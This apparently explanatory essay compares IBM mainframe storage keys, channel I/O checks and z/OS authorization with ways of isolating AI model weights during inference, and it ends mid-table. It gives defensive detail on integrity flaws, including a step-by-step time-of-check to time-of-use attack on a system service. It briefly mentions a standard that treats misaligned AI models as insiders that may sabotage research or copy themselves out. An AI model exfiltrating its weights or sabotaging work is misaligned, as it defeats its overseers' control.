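# Mainframe storage keys as a model for isolating AI model weights

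## What does it mean to isolate model weights from the machine that runs them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. The model computes every answer from these numbers and the user's input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so they are worth protecting. This is difficult because the inference server (the computer and the software that answers requests) must load the weights into memory and read them to answer any request. The server also runs an operating system, device drivers, monitoring tools and sometimes other customers' programs. Isolating the weights means letting only the program that needs them read them.

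Engineers faced a version of this problem decades before large AI models existed. IBM's mainframes, large computers built to run many programs side by side, attach a storage key to each 4-kilobyte block of memory and check it whenever a program or an input/output channel accesses the block. How well this design would protect AI weights depends on what the weights are, where they travel inside a server and which attackers their owner wants to stop.

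### What the weights are and how big they get

Most later work on the subject takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which counts all of a model's learnable parameters as weights. RAND concentrated on weights because they condense everything expensive about a leading model, namely the training data, the improvements in method, and the computing time, which RAND puts at thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4. A thief who has the weights avoids those expenses but still needs enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and a description of the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of the arithmetic. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

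The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, two terabytes at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on fast model loading, describes a case in which four accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic) each hold 217 gigabytes of weights, or 868 gigabytes in all.

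RAND expects the weights' size to help the defender, since a very large file is easier to catch on its way out. That is probably true at the edge of the building, but much less so inside the machine. A terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to leave through a fully used 10-gigabit network line. The link between processor and accelerator in the *FlashBoot* machines carried about 185 gigabytes per second, enough to move one accelerator's whole share of the weights in 1.2 seconds. Ordinary loading software handles the weights as many separate pieces, so it took 45 to 67 seconds to do the same job even with the files already in memory, which is still a short wait for an attacker.

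### From storage to the accelerator

Before a server starts, its weights are files on a disk or on network storage. They usually reach the accelerator through host memory, the memory attached to the main processor. *UMLoad* (2026) examines several common loading programs and describes the steps. A program first maps the weight files, which lets it read their contents at memory addresses. As it reads those addresses, the operating system loads the data into the page cache, a part of host memory that keeps file contents for reuse. The program then allocates memory on the accelerator and copies the weights there, either directly from the mapped files or through a staging buffer, which is also in host memory.

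In a data center, the weights usually end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the accelerator's own memory, and stay there for as long as the server answers requests. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up delays in the inference software vLLM, reports that weights in vLLM's default file format also pass through host memory first. The study also tested a loader that streams the weights directly into GPU memory, so this extra step results from how current software works, and an owner can partly avoid it.

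Copies of weights can also remain in memory after they are no longer needed. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training cluster of 504 GPUs and reports restarts in which programs read more data than the network storage had delivered. The extra data came from the page cache, which still held it from the previous session. When the cluster saved its work, it first copied the model to a staging buffer in host memory, and it reused the same buffer for every save. The cluster trained models and did not serve them to users, but an inference server that reads its files through the page cache can leave weights there in the same way. Clearing the accelerator's memory would not remove them. RAND's list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and weights left in a page cache fit that description.

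### What else on the machine can reach memory

A few terms from computer architecture describe the other possible readers, and the rest of the comparison leans on them.

The **kernel** is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, starts and stops programs, and controls devices. It runs in **privileged state**, a processor mode that allows instructions ordinary programs can't use, including those that change memory protection.

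**Virtual memory** gives each program its own set of addresses, which the processor translates into real memory locations using tables. The kernel writes those tables, and an ordinary program cannot reach a location that isn't in its tables.

A **hypervisor** sits beneath the kernel and divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, each with its own kernel. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent parts of a machine to different customers. Without special hardware protection, a hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

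**Direct memory access** (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without the processor handling each transfer. Accelerators, network cards and disks depend on it. The processor's translation tables do not govern these transfers, so they go unchecked unless another mechanism checks them.

The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware, software and people whose failure would break a security guarantee. It includes people because an administrator who can replace the kernel can do whatever the kernel can do. If the guarantee is that nobody steals the weights from an ordinary server, the base includes the kernel, the hypervisor, several devices and their firmware, and a number of employees. Much of the work on isolating weights is an attempt to shorten that list.

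### Secrecy and integrity

An attacker can break the secrecy of weights in memory by reading them, or their integrity by writing to them. Stealing the weights requires only read access. An attacker with write access can ruin the model's answers or plant a hidden behaviour in it without learning anything about the model. Making the memory read-only for every program stops tampering but does not prevent copying.

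Integrity is in one respect easier to protect than secrecy. Ordinary inference does not need to change the weights once they are in place, so a server could forbid all writes to them, but it must still allow inference to read them. Protecting secrecy also requires protecting the integrity of the inference program's code, because an attacker who can alter that code can make the program copy out the weights.

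RAND's 2024 report covered only theft, copying and mimicry, and left out integrity. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for purpose-built facilities that protect both the secrecy and the integrity of weights against the most advanced states.

### Three parties and the need for plaintext

Whether a reader is an intruder depends on who owns what. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation. The **model owner** trained or adapted the model and wants the weights kept secret. The **data owner** is the user, who sends in text or images and wants both the inputs and the answers kept secret. The **service provider**, such as a cloud company, supplies the computers and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. Each would prefer not to have to trust the others.

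A developer that serves its own model from its own data center is both model owner and service provider, and it worries about intruders and its own staff. If it rents machines from a cloud company or installs the model on a customer's premises, someone else administers the hardware that holds the weights. The operating system and the people who maintain it may then belong to a party the owner does not want to trust.

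Encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but not while they are in use. Inference multiplies the input by the weights over many steps, and the arithmetic requires the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted numbers, would in principle solve this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, so they treat full decryption as a requirement. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes even the most protected arrangement as one in which inference operates on unencrypted weights.

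In a reference design from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the owner's model arrives encrypted, and a separate service checks evidence about the hardware and software before it releases the key. The inference program can read the weights inside protected memory only after that. The encryption the model arrived with no longer protects the weights at that point, so their secrecy depends on which other software, devices and people can read the same memory.

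*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) holds that only trusted execution environments can close this window of exposure. These are hardware-isolated areas whose memory the operating system cannot read. The conclusion follows if the owner does not trust the operating system. An owner who does trust it has less demanding options, and the mainframe is the most thoroughly engineered example of a machine built on that trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not extend that trust, and their requirements allow only the inference service, not the kernel, to access the weights. For models with dangerous capabilities, they also raise the possibility of denying the model owner's staff direct access to the weights from the start of training.

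### How strong an attacker

How much of the machine an owner can safely trust depends on who is attacking it. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind an operation. They then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each one is for each class. They used those estimates to set five security levels, one for each class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends them from weights to the know-how behind the models.

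| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
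| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels rest on the judgment of experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but differed widely about the top ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would suffice against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. From SL4 upward, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and wants the essential security assumptions built into hardware. A kernel is software, so an owner who aims at SL4 cannot rely on the kernel alone to keep the weights secret.

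RAND's 2024 report called SL5 unattainable at the time. By August 2026, RAND thought operators could build SL5 inference centers with proven technologies if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Few commercial services could work under those conditions, and RAND recommends such centers mainly for national security and emergency response.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, keeps RAND's description of the top attacker, including the figures of a thousand people and a billion dollars. It adds to RAND's account of what the attacker wants and who the attacker might be. Its main use case is an AI laboratory close to fully automating its own research, where a rival state has reason to sabotage the model as well as steal it. The draft therefore protects integrity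 and availability as well as secrecy, and covers research software and the models' inputs and outputs as well as weights. It also counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a kind of insider that may try to sabotage research or copy itself out, although this first version contains no measures specific to them. Such insiders are a problem for any memory protection scheme, because the suspect is then a workload that must have access to the weights.

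### Two tests for any mechanism

Storage keys, page tables, encrypted memory and locked-down accelerators are very different devices, but the same two tests apply to all of them.

One test of isolation is who sets the access rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example from cloud computing. A model owner stores encrypted weights with a cloud company and keeps the decryption key in that company's key-management service, which releases the key according to a written policy. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can get permission to decrypt the weights with a small edit to the policy, without breaking the encryption. On an ordinary server, the kernel sets the access rules for memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can change those rules too.

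Isolation also depends on **which accesses the hardware or software checks against that rule**. A processor may check every read by every program and still leave the weights exposed to a network card that uses DMA. Its checks may cover host memory but not HBM, where the weights are held most of the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about accelerator debugging features such as memory dumps, which can carry data out of an otherwise closed area.

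## How does a mainframe check every memory reference?

IBM mainframe hardware compares two small numbers whenever a program reads or writes memory. One is part of the storage key attached to the block of memory, and the other, the PSW key, belongs to the running program. The hardware makes the same kind of comparison when a device transfers data. The design therefore covers memory accesses well, but how much the checks achieve depends on how the operating system assigns the keys.

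### The two keys

IBM calls memory "storage", a read a "fetch" and a write a "store", and the names of the controls follow that usage. The storage key is a 7-bit field, one for each 4-kilobyte block, and IBM's *Storage protection* gives its layout:

| Bits | Name | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | Access-control bits | Hold a number from 0 to 15, which the hardware compares with the PSW key |
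| 4 | Fetch-protection bit | 0 means the check applies only to writes; 1 means it applies to reads too |
| 5 | Reference bit | Normally turns to 1 when anything reads or writes the block |
| 6 | Change bit | Turns to 1 when anything writes to the block |

"A block with key 8" is shorthand for a block whose access-control bits hold the number 8.

The reference and change bits record which blocks programs have used and altered. The operating system uses them to choose what to move to disk when memory runs short, but they do not affect whether an access succeeds. The change bit could also help detect tampering with model weights, because a bit that turned to 1 after loading would be a sign that the weights had been altered. It would not identify the culprit, and system software can reset it. The reference bit cannot reveal theft in the same way, because legitimate reads also set it.

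A control-block listing that IBM publishes for z/VM, its mainframe hypervisor, shows how system software handles the key as a byte. The access-control bits form the first hexadecimal digit. In the second digit, the fetch-protection bit adds 8, the reference bit adds 4 and the change bit adds 2. The key byte for a fetch-protected block with key 8 is therefore 88 before any program accesses the block, 8C after a read and 8E after a write.

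The program status word (PSW) is the register that describes the running program. It contains the address of the next instruction, a bit for privileged state (which IBM calls supervisor state), and other settings. The PSW key is four bits long, in bits 8 to 11, so it too is a number from 0 to 15.

Storage keys are kept outside ordinary memory, so a program can't change one by writing to an address. Changing a key takes a special instruction that works only in supervisor state. Each 4,096-byte block has a seven-bit key, an overhead of about 0.02 percent. One terabyte of weights would fill about 244 million blocks, and their keys would take up about 214 megabytes.

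### The access rule

IBM's *What is storage protection?* (2010) describes the rule separately for writes and reads. The two cases combine into one short procedure:

```
check(access, psw_key, block):
    if psw_key == 0:
        allow
    if psw_key == block.access_control:
        allow
    if access == READ and block.fetch_protection == 0:
        allow
    otherwise:
        raise a protection exception
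```

Apart from key 0, the hardware does not rank the keys. It tests only whether the program's key equals the block's key, so a program with PSW key 7 has no authority over blocks with key 8, or vice versa. Any ranking among keys 1 to 15 comes from how the operating system assigns them to programs.

The rule also applies equally to reading instructions and reading data, so a program that can execute code in a fetch-protected block can also read that code as data.

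If the check fails on a write, the block stays unchanged. The processor suppresses or terminates the instruction and starts an interruption, saving the current PSW at a fixed place in memory and loading a new one from another. The new PSW points to the operating system's handler, which can end the program.

The processor checks the key on every memory reference except those it makes for its own bookkeeping, such as saving a PSW during an interruption or reading the tables that translate virtual addresses. A program can't choose the target of those accesses unless it can alter the tables or the fixed memory locations the processor uses.

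### Four blocks and three programs

Take four blocks of memory:

- Block A has key 0 and no fetch protection. It holds system information that any program may read.
- Block B has key 7 and fetch protection. It holds data that belongs to a database.
- Block C has key 8 and no fetch protection.
- Block D has key 8 and fetch protection.

An ordinary program runs under PSW key 8, the database under PSW key 7, and part of the operating system under PSW key 0. Suppose for now that all three can form an address for each of the four blocks.

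| Block | Access | PSW key 8 | PSW key 7 | PSW key 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (key 0, reads open) | Read | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A (key 0, reads open) | Write | Exception | Exception | Allowed |
| B (key 7, fetch-protected) | Read | Exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| B (key 7, fetch-protected) | Write | Exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| C (key 8, reads open) | Read | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
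| C (key 8, reads open) | Write | Allowed | Exception | Allowed |
| D (key 8, fetch-protected) | Read | Allowed | Exception | Allowed |
| D (key 8, fetch-protected) | Write | Allowed | Exception | Allowed |

The database cannot read block D, although most people would call the database the more trusted program. Block D has fetch protection, so only programs with key 8 or key 0 can read it.

Suppose that block B holds model weights and the inference program runs under key 7. The ordinary program can neither copy nor alter the weights. If somebody clears the fetch-protection bit, the ordinary program still can't alter the weights, but it can copy all of them. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on one bit per block. The keys would not protect the weights from anything running under key 0, however that bit is set.

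IBM taught the rule with a similar exercise in its training material for the 2030, the processor of a small early System/360 model. Students had to work out which of four blocks, with keys 0 to 3, a program running under PSW key 2 could read and which it could alter. On a machine that protects only against writes, the program can read all four but alter only the block with key 2.

### The key belongs to the real block

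On a current mainframe, the processor translates a program's virtual address, then checks the key of the real block at the resulting address. IBM's *Key-controlled protection*, part of the documentation for a security evaluation of Linux on IBM machines, describes the check as applying to the absolute address, the final address after translation.

This matters when two programs share memory. Suppose an inference program and a monitoring program each have their own address space (IBM's term for a program's private set of virtual addresses), and the operating system has mapped block B into both. The two programs may use different virtual addresses for the block, but it still has only one key, so the monitoring program fails the check under key 8 whichever address it uses.

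The same property limits what the key can control. If both programs run under key 7, the storage key cannot let one write while restricting the other to reading. The operating system would need to do that with the translation tables, which have their own write-protection setting and can differ between address spaces. Intel's memory keys are instead stored in the page-table entries, so each key applies to a mapping.

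A storage key also does not move with the data in its block. If a program under key 7 copies weights from block B to block C, the copy has block C's key, and any program that can address block C can read it unless the block is fetch-protected. Copies of the weights in a page cache or staging buffer would therefore also need to be in fetch-protected blocks. When the operating system moves a block's contents to disk and gives the memory to another program, it has to set a suitable key for the new contents.

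On recent machines, the operating system can map a whole megabyte, or 256 blocks, with one table entry, and that entry can contain its own access-control and fetch-protection bits. The processor can then use those bits in place of the 256 separate keys. Software that holds hundreds of gigabytes of weights would probably use such large mappings for speed, so the rule that each block has exactly one key would not always apply to it.

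IBM's 4300 processors also had a mode in which storage keys applied to virtual memory instead of real memory, according to *System/360 and Beyond*, a 1981 history of the architecture by the IBM engineer Padegs. That mode served an operating system with a single address space, so two address spaces never mapped the same block.

### Input and output

A mainframe also has to check transfers by devices, because a program could otherwise use a disk to get data that it isn't allowed to read directly. Separate processors called channels move data between devices and memory while the main processor does other work. A channel follows a channel program, which is a list of commands that each give a memory address and a number of bytes. Every channel program has its own 4-bit key.

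On System/360, the first machines with storage keys, the sequence ran as follows.

1. The operating system built the channel program in memory.
2. It wrote the key and the address of the first command into a fixed location, the channel address word.
3. It issued an instruction called START I/O, which worked only in supervisor state.
4. The channel read the channel address word and carried out the commands, comparing its key with the storage key of each block it used.
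5. If the keys did not match where protection applied, the channel ended the transfer and reported the mismatch in a status word.

Current machines hold the key in a different structure, the operation-request block, but the idea is the same. Channels follow the same rule as programs, and key 0 passes every check. The command names can be confusing, because a "write" command reads data from memory and sends it to a device, so only a fetch-protected block can stop it.

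Suppose the ordinary program from the worked example asks the operating system to write block B to disk. If the operating system starts the channel program under key 8, the transfer ends because the block has key 7 and fetch protection. If it carelessly uses key 0, the channel copies the block to disk. The hardware checks the transfer in both cases, but the result depends on which key the operating system supplied.

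IBM had good reason to apply key checks to channels from the start. Padegs notes that on Stretch, an earlier and more experimental IBM computer, unauthorized input from a device could modify the operating system. Ordinary servers face the same problem with direct memory access, which page tables do not govern. The mainframe uses one key system for both programs and devices, and I/O-heavy inference servers would have more reason to copy this than any other mainframe feature.

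### How z/OS assigns the sixteen keys

The hardware gives a special meaning only to key 0, or to key 9 when the operating system switches on an option described below. The other assignments are conventions of the operating system. On z/OS, IBM's main mainframe operating system, IBM assigns them like this:

| Key | Assigned to |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The supervisor and other system functions that need access to all memory |
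| 1 | The job scheduler, the job entry subsystem (JES), APPC (communication between programs) and TSO/E (interactive sessions) |
| 2 | Reserved |
| 3 | Availability manager |
| 4 | Reserved |
| 5 | Data management, including the opening and closing of files |
| 6 | VTAM, which handles networking |
| 7 | The IMS and Db2 database systems |
| 8 and 9 | All ordinary programs in virtual memory ("V=V") |
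| 10 to 15 | Programs whose virtual addresses equal their real addresses ("V=R"), each with a key of its own |

Keys 0 to 7 are for the system and the large IBM products that extend it. Separate keys for networking and databases limit the damage from mistakes. Faulty networking software running under key 6 cannot overwrite a database's memory under key 7, even though both are system software and may have memory in areas that every address space maps.

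Each V=R program gets its own key, which allows up to six of them at once. This is probably because their channel programs can use real memory addresses directly, so the key must confine their I/O because address translation does not.

### Why most programs share key 8

Sixteen key values are far too few to give every program its own. Key 0 is left for the system, so on a machine without virtual memory, keys 1 to 15 could separate at most fifteen programs. A mainframe today may run thousands of address spaces.

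Storage keys provide only 16 classes, so IBM separates users with address translation, which can manage thousands of address spaces (Greiner, 2012, *Dual Address Space & Linkage-Stack Architecture*, a talk by one of IBM's mainframe architects). Each address space has its own translation tables, so one user's program normally has no address for another user's memory. IBM gives most users the same key, key 8, because their private address spaces already isolate them.

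The earlier assumption that all three programs could address all four blocks is therefore unrealistic for much of a z/OS system. Two users' programs running under key 8 would pass the key check on each other's blocks, but normally neither can address the other's. Storage keys matter mainly in memory that many address spaces share, where they separate ordinary programs from the system and parts of the system from one another.

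IBM warns programmers in *Selecting fetch protected or non-fetch protected storage* that fetch protection in key 8 stops only accidental access, because any program can switch to PSW key 8. The PSW key mask controls which keys a program can switch to. Greiner describes it as a 16-bit field with one bit for each key, which some instructions treat as an extension of the PSW key. A program limited to ordinary keys can't use those instructions to give itself key 0 or key 7.

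If an inference program ran under key 8 in its own address space, translation tables would separate it from other users, much as they do on any server, and the storage key would add hardly any protection against those users. For the key to matter, the weights would have to be in fetch-protected blocks with a key that ordinary programs cannot adopt, such as one of the two reserved system keys, and the inference program would have to run under that key. But z/OS treats any program with a PSW key from 0 to 7 as authorized, so the owner would be giving extra privileges to a large, frequently updated program in order to keep other software away from the weights.

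### Three controls that change the result

IBM writes that key 0 gets access in "almost any situation", and the "almost" is there for a reason. Three switches in one of the processor's control registers modify the rule, one by adding a restriction and two by removing one. The full definitions are in the *z/Architecture Principles of Operation*, the manual that IBM's *z/Architecture Reference Summary* (2022) condenses for programmers. With all three included, the check looks like this:

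```
check(access, address, psw_key, block):
    if access == WRITE and low_address_protection is on
       and address is in 0-511 or 4096-4607:
        raise a protection exception
    if psw_key == 0 or psw_key == block.access_control:
        allow
    if storage_protection_override is on
       and block.access_control == 9:
        allow
    if access == READ and block.fetch_protection == 0:
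        allow
    if access == READ and fetch_protection_override is on
       and address is in 0-2047:
        allow
    otherwise:
        raise a protection exception
```

The addresses here are the ones the program uses, before translation.

**Low-address protection** blocks writes to the memory that the processor relies on during interruptions. Broadcom's documentation for MVS/XA, a predecessor of z/OS, gives the range as addresses 0 to 511. The current architecture adds 4096 to 4607. The lower range includes the new PSWs that the processor loads when it takes an interruption. Each contains a PSW key and a supervisor-state bit, so anyone who could overwrite one could make the processor run code of their choice in supervisor state under key 0.

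The restriction applies even to programs with PSW key 0. Programs, including system software, often write at or near address 0 when they use an address variable before giving it a value. System code must switch the protection off before updating the area, so the protection mainly guards against errors by privileged software.

**Fetch-protection override** lets programs read addresses 0 to 2047, the first half of a 4-kilobyte block, even if the block is fetch-protected. The operating system can thus keep the second half secret while leaving the first half readable, which a single storage key can't do. The override has no obvious use for weights, which fill whole blocks.

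**Storage-protection override** lets a program read and write any block with key 9 that it can address, whatever the program's PSW key. IBM calls 9 the "open" key in its z/VM listing for this reason. The option exists largely for CICS, IBM's transaction server, which banks and other large organisations use to run many small application programs at high speed.

CICS runs its own code and its customers' applications in the same address space, so translation tables do not protect CICS from a faulty application. CICS therefore keeps its own code and data in key 8 and runs the applications under key 9. An application that tries to overwrite CICS's data in key 8 causes an exception. But CICS also has to read and write the applications' data, and under the basic rule a program with key 8 cannot write to a block with key 9. The override allows CICS to make these writes, while the applications still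 cannot write to CICS's blocks.

An inference server is similar if it loads plug-ins or customer code into the same process as the weights. The weights could be in fetch-protected blocks with key 8 and the plug-ins under key 9. The inference program could then work on the plug-ins' data, but a plug-in that read from a wrong address would cause an exception instead of reading the weights. I would not expect this to stop a malicious plug-in, since any program can switch to key 8. It also would not separate plug-ins from one another, because they would all share key 9. Any weights that ended up in a block with key 9 would have no key protection.

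### From write protection to the 7-bit key

Storage protection came to System/360 from Stretch, but System/360 was the first compatible family of machines that IBM built around this feature. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) explained the main design decisions when IBM announced the family in April 1964. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks wanted machines that could supervise themselves and switch between programs without an operator's help. The requirements they listed for this included "tamper-proof storage protection", a protected supervisor program, and supervisor control of all input and output. The paper's table of operation codes already included the instructions for setting and inspecting keys.

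The original key had only the four access-control bits, and it protected only against writes. According to Greiner, IBM added the fetch-protection bit later. By early 1967 IBM offered both kinds of protection as features for System/360, with fetch protection as an addition to write protection, and the full key had five bits. Starting with write protection makes sense for the problem of the time, which was to keep one program's errors from destroying another program or the supervisor. A program that reads the wrong memory usually harms only itself. The priority would be reversed for weights, because an attacker steals them by reading them.

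Each key on the System/360 covered 2,048 bytes of memory. The machine's 24-bit addresses could reach 16 megabytes, so a full-sized memory would have needed 8,192 keys. IBM later doubled the block to 4 kilobytes, and Greiner, whose slides give that figure for the original design, seems to have applied the later size to the first machines. The original, smaller block probably explains why fetch-protection override ends after exactly 2,048 bytes.

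The reference and change bits arrived with virtual memory on System/370, the successor to System/360, and extended the storage key to seven bits. Greiner dates address translation to 1971, while Padegs says IBM introduced virtual storage on System/370 in August 1972 with the Models 158 and 168. I would trust the later date because Padegs wrote much closer to the events. One System/360 machine, the Model 67, had offered virtual memory from 1965, and IBM based much of the System/370 design on it. The instructions for handling PSW keys followed in February 1973.

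Before virtual memory, storage keys were the only thing that kept programs apart in memory. Virtual memory's translation tables then separated the users, and IBM kept the keys to protect the system and the memory that users share. The architecture has kept them through the move to 31-bit and then 64-bit addresses, up to the z17 models, which *IBM z17 Technical Introduction* (White and Palacio, 2026) presents as IBM's newest mainframes.

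## Why must the mainframe trust its operating system?

The processor compares a program's key with a memory block's key, regardless of who set them. On a mainframe, the operating system sets both keys and lets certain other programs set them too. If storage keys guard model weights, all of this software can read the weights at any time, and a bug in any of it can pass the weights to an unauthorized program.

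### Who can change the keys

A program must be in supervisor state to change a storage key, but it can sometimes change its own PSW key outside that state with the instruction SET PSW KEY FROM ADDRESS. In problem state, the unprivileged mode in which applications run, the instruction works only for keys that the PSW key mask allows, according to Cebula's *The Program Status Word (PSW)* (2014), an IBM training talk.

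An ordinary program's mask normally allows it to use only its own key and key 9. IBM's *Generating an SVC* describes MODESET, the z/OS service that changes a program's state and key. When MODESET puts a program into problem state, it turns on the mask bits for those two keys and normally turns off the rest. A program with key 8 therefore has the mask 0000000011000000. If it tries to use key 7, the processor raises an exception because the bit for that key is zero.

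Greiner notes that the processor does not check the mask in supervisor state, so a program in that state can use any key. MODESET can give a program supervisor state and key 0 if the program is already in supervisor state, has a PSW key from 0 to 7, or is approved through the Authorized Program Facility.

System keys 1 to 7 therefore limit the damage from mistakes in system software, but they don't stop hostile code. Hostile code running under key 6 could call MODESET to get key 0, then read or change a database under key 7. The inference program would have the same power if it ran under one of the reserved system keys, so an attacker who took control of it could take over the whole machine.

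### The Authorized Program Facility

The Authorized Program Facility (APF) lets a mainframe's owner authorize programs that are not part of the operating system. The owner keeps a list of authorized libraries, which are collections of program files. A program started from one of these libraries runs with authorization if a programmer also marked it AC(1) when building it.

Broadcom's *Controlling APF Authorization* points out that anyone can mark a program as authorized. The real protection comes from controlling the list of authorized libraries and who can write to them. z/OS doesn't visibly label these libraries, so an administrator could give someone write access to one without realizing it was authorized.

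z/OS also assumes a good deal about the code in these libraries. Large programs consist of several modules that call one another. If the first module has authorization, z/OS assumes that the later ones are secure as long as they come from authorized libraries or the system's shared program area. IBM's *Guidelines for using APF* makes the owner responsible for ensuring that this assumption holds.

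IBM's *What is the authorized program facility?* says an authorized program "can do virtually anything that it wants". Such a program can enter supervisor state, alter the system's internal records and turn off logging. If it stole weights, it could therefore stop the machine from recording the theft.

### What IBM promises

IBM issued its first system integrity statement in 1973 for MVS, the predecessor of z/OS, and its definition of system integrity has hardly changed since. Under the statement, any program "not authorized by a mechanism under the installation's control" (IBM's word for the customer's site is "installation") must not be able to bypass store or fetch protection, access a resource that the security product RACF protects, or gain control in an authorized state.

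IBM's promise thus covers only unauthorized programs. Authorization lets a program ignore fetch protection. Because the customer decides which programs to authorize, it cannot expect IBM to stop one of them from copying out the weights.

The earlier text of the statement promises that when somebody reports an integrity problem in IBM's own system, "IBM will always take action to resolve it." A later text limits this promise to releases that IBM still supports and reserves the right to change the policy. IBM's *System Integrity* commits the company to investigating every report and, if it confirms the problem, taking appropriate action, which may be a fix or a workaround. An owner of weights would have a supplier that treats any bypass of fetch protection by an ordinary program as a defect to repair.

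### How an ordinary program can misuse an authorized one

Ordinary programs often need work that only authorized code can do, and they can request it in two main ways. A supervisor call (SVC) starts an operating system routine in supervisor state. A program call (PC) starts a routine that system software has registered in advance, which may have more authority than the caller and may run in another address space. In both cases the caller usually supplies the addresses where the routine will read data or write results.

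Suppose a logging service runs under key 0. It accepts the address and length of a message and copies the message to a log that the caller can read. A caller with key 8 gives it the address of a fetch-protected block that holds model weights under key 7, in memory that both the caller and the service can address. The caller can't read this block itself, but the processor lets the service read it because the service's PSW key is 0. The service then copies part of the weights into the log.

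The processor applied the access rule correctly throughout. The mistake was that the service used its own authority to carry out the caller's choice. Security researchers call a program that does this a **confused deputy**.

In *When is a program check not just a program check?*, IBM security engineer Kasper (2025) writes that unauthorized programs generally cannot break z/OS integrity unless an authorized program helps them, on purpose or by accident. Kasper adds that the accident can be as simple as copying input without the caller's key. z/OS offers ordinary programs many services, and any that accepts an address could contain this error.

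### Copying with the caller's key

IBM's remedy is to make the processor check the caller's address against the caller's key, even though a more powerful program is doing the copying. The instruction MOVE WITH KEY uses two keys at once. The PSW key applies to the destination, and a second key, which the service puts in a register, applies to the source. The logging service would use it like this:

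```
log_service(address, length):        # runs under PSW key 0
    move_with_key(
        destination = own_buffer,    # processor checks key 0
        source      = address,       # processor checks key 8
        length      = length)
    write own_buffer to the log
```

If the caller passes the address of its own message, the copy succeeds. If it passes the address of the weights, the processor compares key 8 with key 7, finds that fetch protection is on, and raises an exception. The caller can therefore get only data that it could already read directly.

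One execution of the instruction moves at most 256 bytes, so the service repeats it for longer messages. A program in problem state can use a second key only if its PSW key mask allows it. Without this restriction, an ordinary program could name key 0. Two related instructions, MOVE WITH SOURCE KEY and MOVE WITH DESTINATION KEY, let a service apply the second key to the source or the destination, respectively. A service that returns results needs the destination version because the caller chooses where the data goes.

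Similar instructions move data between address spaces. When a program call moves to another address space, the caller's space becomes the secondary one. MOVE TO PRIMARY then uses the second key to fetch data from the caller's space, and MOVE TO SECONDARY uses it to send data back.

These instructions strengthen the design because the processor itself checks the caller's rights at the moment of access on each copy. But the programmer still has to use them. An ordinary move instruction in the same service would use key 0 for both the source and the destination. It would work correctly for every honest caller, so normal testing could easily miss the mistake.

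### Why checking first and writing later fails

A programmer might instead test the address once under the caller's key and then do the rest of the work under key 0. Schmitz (2013), in *Coding for System Integrity in z/OS for ISVs*, an IBM presentation for software vendors, shows how a caller can defeat this. The service in the example has to write a four-byte result to an address that the caller chose:

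1. The caller passes the address of an ordinary area with key 8.
2. The service switches to the caller's key and combines the four bytes with themselves, using an operation that leaves their values unchanged. This is a test write, and it would raise an exception if the caller had no right to write there.
3. The test succeeds, and the service switches back to key 0.
4. A timer that the caller set earlier runs out. The caller's timer routine interrupts the service and releases the area.
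5. The operating system reuses the address for memory with key 0.
6. The service resumes and writes its result there under key 0, overwriting system data.

The test was accurate when the service made it, but by the time of the write, the same address led to different memory. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The timer makes the flaw practical to exploit because the caller can arrange the interruption instead of waiting for one to happen by chance. *Don't be the one* (Woolley and Kasper, 2024), an IBM talk on integrity flaws, also lists cancellations and terminal interrupts among the ways to interrupt system code.

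MOVE WITH DESTINATION KEY would close the gap, because the processor checks the key as part of the write. If the memory's key had changed in the meantime, the write would fail.

A caller can use the same trick on lengths. IBM's *z/OS System Integrity* (2003) gives the example of a service that reads the length of the caller's data from the caller's own memory. The caller can change the length after the service first reads it but before the service copies the data. The service then copies more than it should, even though it uses the caller's key for the copy. A safe service copies the length into its own memory once, then checks and uses only that copy.

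### Six patterns of error

Woolley and Kasper sort the flaws that IBM's engineers look for into six patterns. One of them involves a control block, a record that system software keeps about something it manages, such as a task or an open file.

| Pattern | The mistake | The remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
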